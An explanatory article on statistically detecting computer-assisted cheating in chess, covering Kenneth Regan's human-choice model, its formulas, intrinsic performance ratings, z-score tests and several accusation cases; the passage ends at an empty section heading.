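# Detecting when an action came from a superhuman optimizer rather than a human

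## The problem, and why chess met it first

Detecting computer assistance means working out from a record of decisions whether they came from a person, a program, or a person with a program's help. The record may be the moves of a chess game, the answers in an exam, or the actions of an account on a website. Chess players ran into the problem early because programs have outplayed every human at chess for years. A chess game also leaves an unusually complete record: each position, every legal move there, and the move played.

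A suspicious record can arise in three ways. A program may act alone, as when someone connects a bot to an online account and leaves it to play. A person may copy a program's choice on every turn. Or a person may consult a program only now and then, which is called selective assistance. A bot and a person who copies every move can produce exactly the same record, so only evidence of how the moves were played can distinguish them. Selective assistance is hard to catch because most of the moves are human. Daniel Keren notes in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) that cheats limit their use of engine moves because detection methods often depend on finding many excellent moves that people rarely find. Chess.com, the largest chess site, treats all three as the same offense. Its *Fair Play Policy* (2024) requires that "all of your moves must be your own" and bans engines, bots and browser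 extensions alike.

### Engines, ratings and the gap

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, along with a score for how well each side stands. Classical engines look ahead through the available moves, the opponent's replies, and the answers to those, then score the resulting positions and assume each side will pick its best move. Some newer engines learned by playing against themselves. Stockfish, the most popular engine, combines classical search with a neural network for scoring positions and is free to download. Scores are usually given in pawns, so +1.50 means the player to move is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a half. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, so a player who chooses a move worth +1.10 when one worth +1.50 was available loses 40 centipawns.

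Human strength has its own scale, named for Arpad Elo. If a player has rating $R_P$ and the opponent has rating $R_O$, the player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_O - R_P)/400}}$$

A player's expected score in a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. It is 0.5 for equally rated players, about 0.76 for a player rated 200 points higher, and about 0.91 for one rated 400 points higher. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024), Kenneth Regan puts an adult beginner near 600, masters between 2,200 and 2,400, and the elite between 2,600 and 2,800. Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, one rank below grandmaster, and he screens tournaments for the International Chess Federation (FIDE).

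In May 2024 Regan listed Stockfish 16 at 3,544, with two rival engines within 15 points, and Magnus Carlsen as the only human above 2,800. Carlsen's rating has since fallen slightly. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives him 2,804 for December 2026, his lowest since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. For ratings of 3,544 and 2,804, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.014 per game against the engine, or roughly one and a half points from a hundred games. A strong amateur rated 2,064 would have the same expected score against Carlsen.

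That calculation is rough, because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, and the rating lists disagree. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 from 3,553 to 3,665, depending on how much time it has to compute its moves. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted by Graham Banks, rates the same engine at 3,829 and 4,093 on two lists for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. The last hundred points of the gap therefore mean little, but its direction and rough size are not in doubt.

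The gap between software and human players gives people a reason to cheat. Regan told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* that ordinary phone software can now easily beat any living player, including Carlsen. A strong player may need the software's help on only one or two moves at a critical moment.

Strong engines also give investigators a way to catch cheaters. Investigators can run an engine over every position in a finished game and measure how much worse each move was than the engine's best move. No human referee could do this reliably for a grandmaster's game, since the referee would often be weaker than the suspect. An engine used this way is a reference engine. To judge how good a move was, it only has to be clearly stronger than the suspect, so it can be a different program from the one the suspect consulted.

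### Four kinds of evidence

The obvious place to start is the quality of the player's moves. Two simple measures are the match rate, which is the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, and the average centipawn loss. Neither is conclusive alone, because good players find good moves. Time magazine reported in 2022 that it is not unusual for a top player to match the computer on every move of a game. So the investigator also needs to estimate how an honest player of the same strength would have played the same positions. Regan does this by using the engine's values and the player's rating to calculate a probability for each legal move.

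"Computers not only play better, they play different," Regan said in a TED talk, quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Chess master crafts software to catch computer-assisted cheating*. In a 2012 test of style at equal strength, former world champion Garry Kasparov looked at five games by human masters of about 2,200 strength and five by engines weakened to the same level. According to Regan, he told them apart. Ten games is a small sample, but a guesser who knew the split was five and five would have only a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them all correctly. The result matters for detecting a program that acts alone, because whoever runs it can always lower its strength. But Kasparov is one of the best players in history, so the result leaves open whether a statistical test could do the same.

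Telemetry is data on how someone made a move, such as the time it took, the clicks, or a switch to another window just before it. Online platforms collect it, but a plain list of moves from a tournament hall contains none. Timing is easy to misread. Regan sorted the moves from the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which pick the challengers for the world titles, by how long the players had thought. The players' average rating was 2,627, but they performed at well over 3,000 on moves they made within five seconds and at about 2,200 on moves that took ten minutes or more. This is probably because players move quickly in easy positions and think longer in hard ones. Fast, near-perfect moves are therefore ordinary in honest play, and any test that uses the clock has to allow for how hard each position was.

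At in-person tournaments, officials can look for physical evidence of cheating. They have caught players consulting phones in bathrooms. In a 2013 case that Regan worked on, a player received buzzes on his thighs in Morse code, probably from a phone in his pocket. In another case, an accomplice walked around the hall and signaled squares of the board by standing behind different chairs. Since 2014, FIDE's guidelines have provided for metal detectors and security cameras. The nearest online substitute is monitoring software. Chess.com made its own program, Proctor, mandatory in prize events in September 2025, and its *Fair Play Update* for November 2025 reports significantly fewer instances of cheating in those events since. The update also reports that the site banned 16 titled players that month and that nearly all of the violations came from ordinary games outside such events, so monitoring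 may have moved some of the cheating elsewhere.

Officials combine these kinds of evidence. Regan reports his results as z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is from what honest play predicts. According to Regan's *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), FIDE treats a z-score of 2.50 as enough when there is also on-site evidence against the player. About one honest player in 160 would reach that score by luck, so it doesn't justify a ban by itself. As of 2022, FIDE had never penalized a player on statistics alone, one of its managers told *Time*.

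### The vocabulary of a test

Every test of this sort starts by assuming that the person acted without help. This is the honest-play hypothesis, which serves as the null hypothesis. The test measures how surprising the record would be if the hypothesis were true. If the surprise is large enough, the test rejects the hypothesis and flags the person.

Regan explains what can go wrong with an example from medicine. Suppose a cancer affects one person in 5,000, and a test for it is 98% accurate. If a clinic tests 5,000 people, one of them has the cancer, and the test will probably find it. But 2% of the healthy people, about 100, will also test positive. The odds are therefore still about 100 to 1 against someone who tests positive having the cancer.

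The same terms apply to cheating tests. The false-positive rate is the share of honest people whom the test flags, 2% in the example. Power is the share of cheats whom it flags, corresponding to the share of cancers that the clinic finds. The base rate is the share of the tested population that is cheating, one in 5,000 in the example. Regan chose that number because it is his estimate of how often people cheat in face-to-face chess.

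People tend to forget that passing a test with low power proves little. In September 2022 Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann and hinted publicly that Niemann had cheated. Regan analyzed Niemann's recent games and found them within the normal range for his rating, but he did not call this an exoneration. He has also acknowledged that a player who takes help only once or twice a game could gain an advantage without setting off his test.

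### The accusations of 2006

Regan came to the subject through a scandal at the 2006 world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik. Kramnik went to the bathroom many times, and Topalov claimed that he was consulting a chess program there. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, released a letter with figures for how closely Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz 9. Frederic Friedel, a cofounder of the chess software company ChessBase, asked in an online chat whether anyone was qualified to evaluate such numbers. Regan later told the Los Angeles Times that he had realized he was qualified.

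Regan tried to reproduce the figures and mostly could not. He found that the tool behind them had a "huge positive bias" toward a finding of cheating. Interpreting a player's rate of agreement with an engine also requires knowing how much an honest player of world-championship class would agree with it in the same positions, and no statistical method existed for that at the time. Regan spent a week of October nights on the problem and eventually built a model that assigns probabilities to moves according to a player's skill. He concluded that the resemblance between an engine's play and that of Kramnik, who won the match, was real but too weak to support the accusation. He put the finished test to use in 2011 and, by his own account, met widespread skepticism. By 2022 it was the only method that FIDE approved.

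Two decades after the match, Kramnik was himself making accusations. From 2023 he posted winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings of named players online, and referred to a weekly Chess.com event as "Cheating Tuesdays". In FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a three-member ethics chamber found by a majority that he had accused people recklessly, using a homemade method that nobody had validated. Experts for FIDE's fair-play commission, including Regan, had reviewed the material. One of them applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks fitted normal statistical variation. Kramnik had argued that publishing accurate statistics accuses nobody, and the chamber's chairman agreed with him in a dissent on that charge. The chamber banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended and a right of appeal. In the case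 file, the grandmaster David Navara described panic attacks and suicidal thoughts after Kramnik's allegations.

### How much cheating there is online

Chess.com closed about 150,000 accounts a month for fair-play violations in 2026. The count was 152,000 in January, according to the site's *Fair Play Update* for that month, 130,217 in March (*From Chess.com Open To Opening Repertoires, Everything's Open*, 2026), and 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) gives 148,623 for June, including 18 accounts that belonged to players with a chess title. The figure people usually quote, 100,000 a month, is out of date, though Keren still uses it in 2026. It comes from TarjeiJS, who reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that the site was closing more than that number each month,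 or 0.3% of its monthly active users.

These figures count flags, so they are only loosely related to the number of cheats. They include any honest players the system flagged by mistake and omit every cheat it missed. They also count accounts, and one person can open several. About 90% of closures are automatic, according to Chess.com's *Titled Review Process Explained*, so no human judges most cases individually. The share of active users who lose their accounts rose from the earlier 0.3% to 0.52% in January 2026, which could mean more cheating, a more sensitive detector, or both.

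Regan estimates that between one in 200 and one in 50 online players cheat, with a higher rate among children. He puts the rate in face-to-face chess between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000. If he is right, cheating is between 25 and 200 times as common online.

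## Predicting what an unaided human would choose

Regan's human-choice model estimates how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each legal move. He and Guy Haworth published it in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), and Regan still uses a revised version. Haworth had been working on models of fallible players since 2003.

The model's only inputs are the reference engine's value for each legal move and the move the player made, so it ignores the pieces, the board and the result of the game. Its main principle is that people find a good move more often when it stands out. If one move is far better than the rest, most players will play it. If five moves are about equally good and the others are much worse, each of the five should have a probability near 20%. A 50% match rate with the engine could therefore be poor in a game full of obvious moves but excellent in one full of close choices.

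### From engine values to probabilities

The calculation starts with the engine's values, in pawns, for the best move ($v_0$) and each alternative ($v_i$). The gap between the two is the raw error. Regan and Haworth shrink this gap when one side is already ahead, because players seem to do the same. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth found that strong players' average error almost doubled when they were 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead, compared with nearly level positions, and more than doubled when they were that far behind. This is probably because people judge a difference in proportion to the overall advantage, as shoppers care more about ten dollars off a shirt than ten dollars off a car, rather than because masters play half as well when they are half a pawn ahead.

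The weight that best evened out the errors was $1/(1+x)$, where $x$ is the size of the advantage. Summing this weight between the two values gives the scaled difference:

$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dx}{1+|x|}$$

On this scale, slipping from a level position to half a pawn down counts as a loss of 0.41, but slipping from three pawns up to two and a half up counts as only 0.13.

In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan considered measuring errors by lost winning chances. An extra pawn is worth more to a strong player than to a beginner, so converting errors to winning chances depends on a rating. Using the player's own rating is circular when the aim is to estimate that player's skill, and any fixed rating is arbitrary. This method did worse than the $1/(1+x)$ scaling in Regan's early tests. By 2018 it had become competitive, but not enough to make him switch.

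The next step turns each scaled difference into a proxy, a number between 0 and 1 for how attractive a move is compared with the best one:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

The best move has a difference of zero, so its proxy is 1. Regan and Haworth describe the player with two parameters, sensitivity ($s$) and consistency ($c$). The proxy falls to 37% when the error equals $s$, so a player with a low $s$ can tell apart nearly equal moves. Raising $c$ lowers the proxies of errors larger than $s$, so a player with a high $c$ seldom makes big mistakes. Regan associates $s$ with strategic judgment and $c$ with tactical skill, although neither involves any chess concept.

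The proxies then determine the probabilities through two conditions:

$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Each move's probability is the best move's probability, $p_0$, raised to a power that grows as the move gets worse. No simple formula gives $p_0$, but a computer can find it by trial and error. Raising $p_0$ raises every move's probability, so only one value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

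Suppose a position has three legal moves, with scaled differences of 0, 0.10 and 0.50 pawns, and $c$ is 0.5. For a player with $s = 0.07$, the second move's proxy is $e^{-\sqrt{0.10/0.07}}$, or 0.303, and the third move's is 0.069. The powers are the reciprocals of these proxies, 3.30 and 14.5, so the equation is $p_0 + p_0^{3.30} + p_0^{14.5} = 1$, which gives $p_0 = 0.695$. The table compares this player with a weaker one whose $s$ is 0.16.

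| Player | Best move | 0.10 worse | 0.50 worse | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.07$ | 69.5% | 30.0% | 0.5% | 0.033 |
| $s = 0.16$ | 60.9% | 33.6% | 5.5% | 0.061 |

In Regan and Haworth's data, $s$ is near the first value for elite grandmasters and near the second for club players rated 1600. The weaker player in the example finds the best move about an eighth less often but makes the half-pawn mistake roughly ten times as often. Because skill changes the blunder rate far more than the match rate, judging players only by how often they match the engine ignores much of the evidence about how good they are.

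### Why the standard formula failed

Most models of choice use a simpler rule called softmax, or the multinomial logit model in economics, which divides each proxy by the sum of all the proxies. For the stronger player in the example, softmax would give 72.9%, 22.1% and 5.0%. It would therefore predict fewer choices of the close second move and ten times as many half-pawn mistakes.

Regan and Haworth's rule is called double-log because the equation becomes simple after taking logarithms twice:

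$$\ln\ln\frac{1}{p_i} - \ln\ln\frac{1}{p_0} = \left(\frac{\delta_i}{s}\right)^c$$

Regan discovered in 2008 that softmax did not work for chess, and *London Calling* (2018) demonstrates the failure on 10,289 positions from a London tournament of 1883. Regan first fitted softmax so that its match rate equaled the players' actual 47.3%, but its other predictions were still wrong. It predicted that players would choose the engine's second-best move 13.8% of the time, when they had chosen it 16.9% of the time. It also predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns per move, when the actual figure was 0.270. Adding $c$ let Regan correct the average loss, but it lowered the prediction for second-best moves to 10.9%, which was even less accurate.

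Regan also fitted the double-log model to only two quantities. It predicted that players would choose the second-best move 17.4% of the time. For the third-best through ninth-best moves, its predictions were all within about 0.2 percentage points of the actual frequencies. He reports that the same pattern held in every tournament he tried.

Under softmax, the odds between two moves depend only on those two moves, whereas under the double-log rule they also depend on which other moves are available. For example, if the player with $s = 0.07$ has three equally good moves and a fourth that is 0.10 worse, softmax makes the fourth move 30% as likely as any one of the good ones, the same ratio as with only one good move. The double-log rule makes it about 8% as likely, down from 43% with only one good move. This drop is plausible because a player who overlooks one good move may still find another.

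Still, Regan chose the rule because it fits, and he had found few precedents for it in other fields. The rule also predicts too many huge errors. For London 1883 it predicted about 69 errors of four pawns or more, but the players made 35. When one move is obvious, its probability should be very close to 1, and the formula then needs very large exponents to make the other probabilities small enough.

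### What the 2011 study found

Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated within 10 points of a fixed mark, such as 2700 or 2600, with slightly wider bands for some of the lower marks, so everyone in a set had nearly the same skill. The games came from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009, and only the last period had enough games for sets as low as 1600. Each set contained between 5,000 and just over 25,000 turns. They left out the first eight moves of every game, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns.

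Regan and Haworth's reference engine was Rybka 3, set to a depth of 13, which nominally means looking 13 single moves ahead. It evaluated up to 50 moves in each position, which took six to eight hours per game on one processor core. The depth was a compromise between computing time and playing strength. From comments by one of Rybka's designers, they estimated that it played at a strength of 2650 to 2700 at this setting, no stronger than the best players in the study. Regan now uses stronger engines and searches more deeply, usually to a depth of 20 to 30 with Stockfish.

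The next task was to find the $s$ and $c$ that best reproduced each set of games. The usual method chooses the values that make the observed moves most probable, but it gave badly wrong match rates and average errors. Fitting the match rate and the average error directly gave poor predictions for second-best and lower moves.

Regan and Haworth settled on a method based on percentiles. For each position, imagine the moves laid end to end from best to worst along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. If the probabilities are right, then over many positions 30% of the played moves should fall below the 0.30 mark, 60% below the 0.60 mark, and so on. A move that straddles a mark counts partly as below it. The best $s$ and $c$ are the ones that make the squared gaps between these percentages and the real ones smallest. Since $c$ varied little, the authors then replaced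 its values with a straight line against rating and fitted $s$ again. These are some of the results for 2006–2009:

| Rating | $s$ | $c$ | Match rate, predicted / actual | Average error, predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% / 56.3% | 0.056 / 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% / 51.8% | 0.072 / 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% / 46.1% | 0.110 / 0.115 |
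| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% / 42.9% | 0.133 / 0.137 |

As player ratings drop from 2700 to 1600, the match rate falls by about a quarter, while the average error grows to nearly two and a half times its size. These real games show the same pattern as the three-move example.

The predicted match rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the actual one in all 22 sets, and slightly too high in 21 of them. This bias favors the accused, because an honest player will tend to match the engine less often than predicted. The model was less reliable for amateurs. For example, players rated 1800 matched the engine a little more often than players rated 1900, and Regan and his coauthors suspect that this is partly due to the quality of the games or of the records.

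The value of $s$ for a given rating hardly changed over three decades. At 2500 it was 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s. A given rating has apparently continued to indicate the same level of skill, so an investigator can look up $s$ and $c$ for a player's rating and calculate what honest play should look like. But the study fitted only averages. A cheating test also requires an estimate of how far honest players stray from the average, and Regan later built z-scores on the same probabilities for that purpose.

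### Rating a performance from its moves

The fit can also run in reverse, estimating a rating from a set of moves, which Regan calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). An IPR depends only on the player's own choices, whereas an ordinary rating depends on who won and can rise because an opponent blundered. An IPR also draws on more data, since a professional might play 50 games in a year but make about 1,500 significant decisions in them.

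Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, gives the procedure. He fits $s$ and $c$ to the player's moves, then calculates how much error a player with those values would make in a fixed set of world-championship positions. Using the same positions for everyone keeps players from looking good merely because their games were quiet. A straight line from the training data converts the expected error per move, $AE$, into a rating:

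$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \times AE$$

For example, the 2400 group had an expected error of 0.0749, which gives an IPR of 2417, so the line passes close to that group.

The error bars come from the model's probabilities. They show how much the average error would vary by chance if the same player faced the same positions again and chose afresh. Regan converts this spread into rating points and multiplies it by 1.4, because early tests suggested the unadjusted 95% intervals were too narrow.

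Regan's analysis of the 1979 Montreal tournament shows how wide these intervals can be. Anatoly Karpov, the reigning world champion, and Mikhail Tal, a former champion, tied for first with 12 points from 18 games. Using Stockfish 11, Regan found an $s$ of 0.016 and a $c$ of 0.307 for Karpov, and an $s$ of 0.026 and a $c$ of 0.365 for Tal. These values are not comparable with the ones in the table because the engine and the scale differ from those of 2011. Karpov was thus better at telling close moves apart, and Tal at avoiding large mistakes. This fits Karpov's reputation as a strategist and Tal's as a tactician.

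Karpov, rated 2705, had an overall IPR of 2625 ± 155, and Tal, rated 2615, had one of 2730 ± 185. The two ranges overlap by more than 200 points, so the moves don't establish that Tal played better. Each man made only about 470 of the moves that count. For all ten players in the tournament, the IPR was 2575 ± 50, and their average rating of 2621 lies just inside that range.

With still more data, the method looks accurate on average. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, pooled 21,397 moves from world-championship matches between 1972 and 2012. The IPR for the pooled moves was 2728, and the players' average rating, weighted by moves, was 2730. The training data included none of these matches and consisted mostly of weaker play. IPRs for single matches still varied widely. Kramnik, rated 2772, had an IPR of 2534 when he lost to Viswanathan Anand in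 2008, and Anand, rated 2791, had an IPR of 2987 in his 2012 match. Each of these two IPRs was based on fewer than 300 moves, so an IPR far above a player's rating in one event can be due to luck.

### Moves that look good at first

The basic model wrongly predicts that tied moves are equally likely and that the engine's best move is always the most likely choice. According to Regan's University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, when Rybka valued two moves as joint best, players chose the one it listed first 58% of the time. The players couldn't see the list. An engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, and the move it lists second in a tie has generally had lower values earlier in the search, so players were favoring the move that looked better at first.

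Tamal Biswas, Regan's doctoral student at the time, found that this effect was much larger than Regan had expected. Biswas measured how far a move's value "swings" as the search deepens. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan reports that players rated about 2700 found the best move 70% of the time when it had little upward swing and only 30% of the time when it had a lot. *Unskewing the Election* (2016) adds that this range appears even when the final values of the moves are equal. Tempting mistakes swing downward, looking good until the search is deep enough to refute them. In one of his 2008 games against Anand, Kramnik made a capture that Stockfish 6 valued favorably from depth 9 to depth 14, before finding the refutation at depth 15.

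Building this into the model took years. Regan first tried adding a parameter for how deeply a player habitually thinks, but the fitting procedure kept getting stuck at poor solutions. He and Biswas then added a third parameter, $h$, for how strongly a move's value at lower depths influences the player. The resulting model fitted large groups of games extremely well, but its results for individual players were unstable.

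A model of human choice can match the overall spread of people's moves even if its predictions for individual moves are unreliable. This matters because a cheating test depends on the model's probabilities for one person's moves. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) illustrates the problem with a field of runners timed by stopped watches, each stuck on a different plausible time. Over many races, the readings can match the real spread of times almost perfectly, even though each reading is unrelated to the runner's actual time.

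Regan now keeps $h$ within tight limits. In his later notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), he concedes that this version doesn't predict as well as it could, but it is stable. It predicts an inferior move as the most likely choice in 10% to 20% of positions, and its predictions are right 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the basic model's. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan (2025) says he trained it on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, at rating levels from 1025 to 2825, and was retraining it on games from 2025 onward.

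The change also reflects Regan's view that weak players play badly because attractive-looking moves distract them, not because they generally prefer worse moves. In several hundred positions with at least five moves within 0.20 pawns of the best, players rated below 1550 still chose the engine's best move clearly more often than any other.

### Chess as a multiple-choice exam

Exam designers have a similar problem, since they want to infer ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. In the model named for Georg Rasch, the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability $\theta$ minus the question's difficulty $b$:

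$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

This is the Elo formula in different units, with the question in place of the opponent. Item-response theory is the wider family of such models, some of which also allow for lucky guesses and for how sharply a question separates strong candidates from weak ones.

Regan and Biswas present their model as an extension of Rasch's to questions with several possible answers. A position is a question, the legal moves are the options, and the engine's values act as partial credit. The model differs from Rasch's mainly in having no separate number for difficulty. An exam designer can estimate difficulty from thousands of people who answered the same question. Few chess positions recur often enough for that, and the ones that do are mostly openings, where many players have memorized the answer. Regan and Biswas instead infer difficulty from how much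 value the model predicts a player will lose.

Regan also tested whether item-response theory, which models how people answer exam questions, applies to chess positions. He took positions with exactly two reasonable moves and plotted how often players of each rating found the better one. The theory predicts an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the rating where the question separates people best. He found only the lower half of an S, which kept getting steeper throughout the human range and would have been steepest at a rating of around 3500. So there is no human rating at which players suddenly start finding the best move, which is another reason why the match rate is an imprecise measure of skill.

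### Are successive moves independent?

The model treats each move as a separate roll of a die whose weights depend on the position. Regan and Haworth acknowledged from the start that this is unrealistic, because players carry out plans over several moves.

The expected number of matches with the engine is the sum of the best-move probabilities, and this holds even when the moves depend on each other. The dependence matters for the spread. If $p_{0,t}$ is the probability of the best move on turn $t$, the variance of the number of matches under independence is

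$$\sigma^2 = \sum_t p_{0,t}\,(1-p_{0,t})$$

If finding one good move makes finding the next more likely, the true variance is larger than it would be if moves were independent. A test that assumes independence will underestimate the probability of ordinary good runs and flag too many honest players.

Time pressure is a clear reason to expect such runs, because a player who is short of time on one move is usually short of time on the next. Regan and colleagues found that errors rise sharply as players approach move 40, the traditional deadline for the first part of the game, and drop back afterward. For players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, Regan estimated an overall IPR of 2175, but only 1540 ± 280 on moves they made with three minutes or less remaining.

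Regan's first remedy was to widen the spread by fixed factors, 1.15 for the number of matches and 1.4 for the average error. If only neighboring moves were dependent, a factor of 1.15 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.16 between one move and the next, and a factor of 1.4 to about 0.48, which is implausibly high. Part of the 1.4 factor probably covers other faults in the model, and Regan and Biswas say that the factors include an allowance for those.

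He now sets the correction by drawing millions of random samples from the training games and widening the spread at each rating level according to how the results vary. He argues that this is enough because the dependence is sparse and mainly links neighboring moves. Time trouble fits that description poorly, since players often use most of their time by move 25 or 30 and then have to hurry until move 40. Resampling can still capture the average effect of time trouble if the samples keep each player's successive moves together. But the correction depends only on rating, so it could be too small for a player who is habitually short of time.

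## Turning a record of moves into a score

The cheating test compares the model's probabilities with the player's actual moves. The investigator takes $s$, $c$ and $h$ from the player's rating instead of fitting them to the suspicious games. Fitting them to those games would treat any engine moves as the player's own, so a cheat would look like a stronger honest player.

Suppose the player made $T$ decisions and picked the engine's first choice on $M$ of them. If $p_{0,t}$ is the predicted probability of the best move on turn $t$, the z-score is

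$$z = \frac{M - \sum_t p_{0,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_{0,t}(1-p_{0,t})}}$$

The z-score is the number of matches beyond what honest play predicts, divided by the standard deviation of that number. In a hundred copies of the three-move position described earlier, the stronger player should match 69.5 times, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If a player of that strength matched 80 times, the z-score would be 2.3. The weaker player should match 60.9 times, so the same 80 matches would give a z-score of 3.9.

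A parallel score uses centipawn loss, scaled as before. The predicted average loss is

$$\overline{\delta}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_i p_{i,t}\,\delta_{i,t}$$

The z-score is this prediction minus the player's actual average loss, divided by the standard deviation, so a positive score means better play than expected. If the moves are independent, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t\left[\sum_i p_{i,t}\,\delta_{i,t}^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_{i,t}\,\delta_{i,t}\Big)^2\right]$$

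*Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) calls the test's third output the EV-match. It counts any move that ties for best as a match, even if the engine lists it second.

### Correcting for dependence

Dependence between successive moves makes both standard deviations too small. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) corrects for this by lowering each z-score by 10% to 15%, which in effect counts 100 moves as 72 to 81 independent ones.

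This correction is mild. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, were far more cautious when they estimated margins of error for general patterns in human play. They treated all the moves in a game as correlated and based their margins on the number of games. With 10,317 games, they had enough data to do this. The same method would give only nine observations for a suspect in a nine-round tournament, too few for a useful test.

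Regan checks the size of the correction on the millions of random samples described earlier. He calls each one a "Frankenstein player", an artificial player made from games at one rating level, usually 4, 9 or 16. Since the games come from ordinary play, the z-scores should follow the bell curve, with about one artificial player in 44 reaching 2 and one in 741 reaching 3. If too many do, the correction is too small. Regan calls a test "safe" when high scores are no more common than the curve predicts.

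Because Regan also adjusts the main z-scores to fit the bell curve on parts of his training games, good results in the trials show only that the arithmetic works for players like those in the training data. It could still be wrong for a player whose rating is inaccurate. Many children had inaccurate ratings after the pandemic because official ratings froze while they kept improving, so Regan had to estimate their strength separately.

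A wrong rating distorts the z-score more as the number of moves grows. On Regan's current figures, the expected match rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points. An honest child whose rating is 300 points too low will make nearly five more matches than expected in 100 moves, or about one standard deviation. Over 900 moves, the same child would have a z-score of about 2.8.

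### Screening and the full test

*Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) describes how Regan carries out the two stages that FIDE's rules call for. In the first stage, screening, a program counts each player's matches and centipawn losses, normally from turn 9 to turn 60, and compares them with broad averages for the player's rating. It then converts the result to the scale of a hundred coin flips, where the expected score is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. Regan labels a score of 65 (three standard deviations above expectation) an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red.

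With enough computing power, the scores for a whole tournament can be ready within an hour of the last game. Arbiters, the officials who supervise play, can use them to decide whom to watch and to check complaints. An engine's top-ranked move changes as it searches, and an accuser may count a match if the suspect's move ranked first at any point. An accuser may also pick out only the stretch of a game where the moves agree. Screening avoids both biases by using the same engine settings and the same range of turns for everyone.

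Regan uses the coin-flip scale partly to remind people that a screening score doesn't prove cheating. In 2023 his screening gave a 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who made only 4 points from 9 games. On a true bell curve, a 75 would occur about once in 3.5 million honest records. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 records a year, so one should appear by chance about every 35 years.

Screening scores can mislead because skill has a fairly small effect on the match rate. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the expected rate of matching Stockfish 16's moves rises only from 39% to 61%. Regan suggests that about 20% of positions have a forced or obvious best move, which almost everyone finds. On the other 80%, the rate would then rise from just under 25% to just over 50%. A player who faces many forced moves can therefore reach a grandmaster's match rate without playing at that level.

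Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 100 moves and matches the engine on 65. Players of that rating average 50, so the screening score is 65. If 20 of every 100 positions are usually forced, the average player finds the best move in 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%. If this player instead faced 40 forced moves, the expected total rises to 40 plus 37.5% of 60, which is 62.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. The z-score then drops from 3 to 0.7, which is an ordinary result.

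The full test makes this adjustment for every position, using the probabilities from the human-choice model, and takes hours of computing per game. Regan reports that the most common result is that the player's positions were more forcing than usual, and that players who score above 65 in screening often fall in the normal range on the full test. Only the full test supports a statistical judgment, and he would consider a verdict based on statistics alone only at a z-score of 5.

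The same arithmetic can also hide a cheat. If the player rated 2100 faced only 5 forced moves, the expected number of matches would be 40.6. Matching 55 times would then give a z-score of 3.0 but a screening score of just 55, and nobody would order a full test on that screening score without other evidence.

*Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) examines the 1979 Montreal tournament, which Karpov and Tal won jointly. Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. But the model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, so about half the gap between them came from the positions they faced.

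For a player rated 2700, the predicted rate was 64.0% in one set of human games and under 47% in positions that Stockfish had faced against other engines. That gap is almost as wide as the gap between a 1400 player and a 2800 player. Regan and colleagues found that people steer games toward positions with fewer reasonable moves than engines do, which helps explain the gap.

A fixed limit, such as punishing anyone who matches an engine's moves 70% of the time, would therefore be unfair. The grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched 69.1% at the 2012 Aeroflot tournament, where a 2700 player would have been expected to match 61.7%, but scored only 3.5 points from 9 games. A more famous example is Kramnik's second game against Topalov in 2006. According to ChessBase (2022), Regan confirmed that Kramnik had matched an engine on more than 80% of his moves, but found the rate quite normal once he removed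 the forced ones.

### What the platforms use

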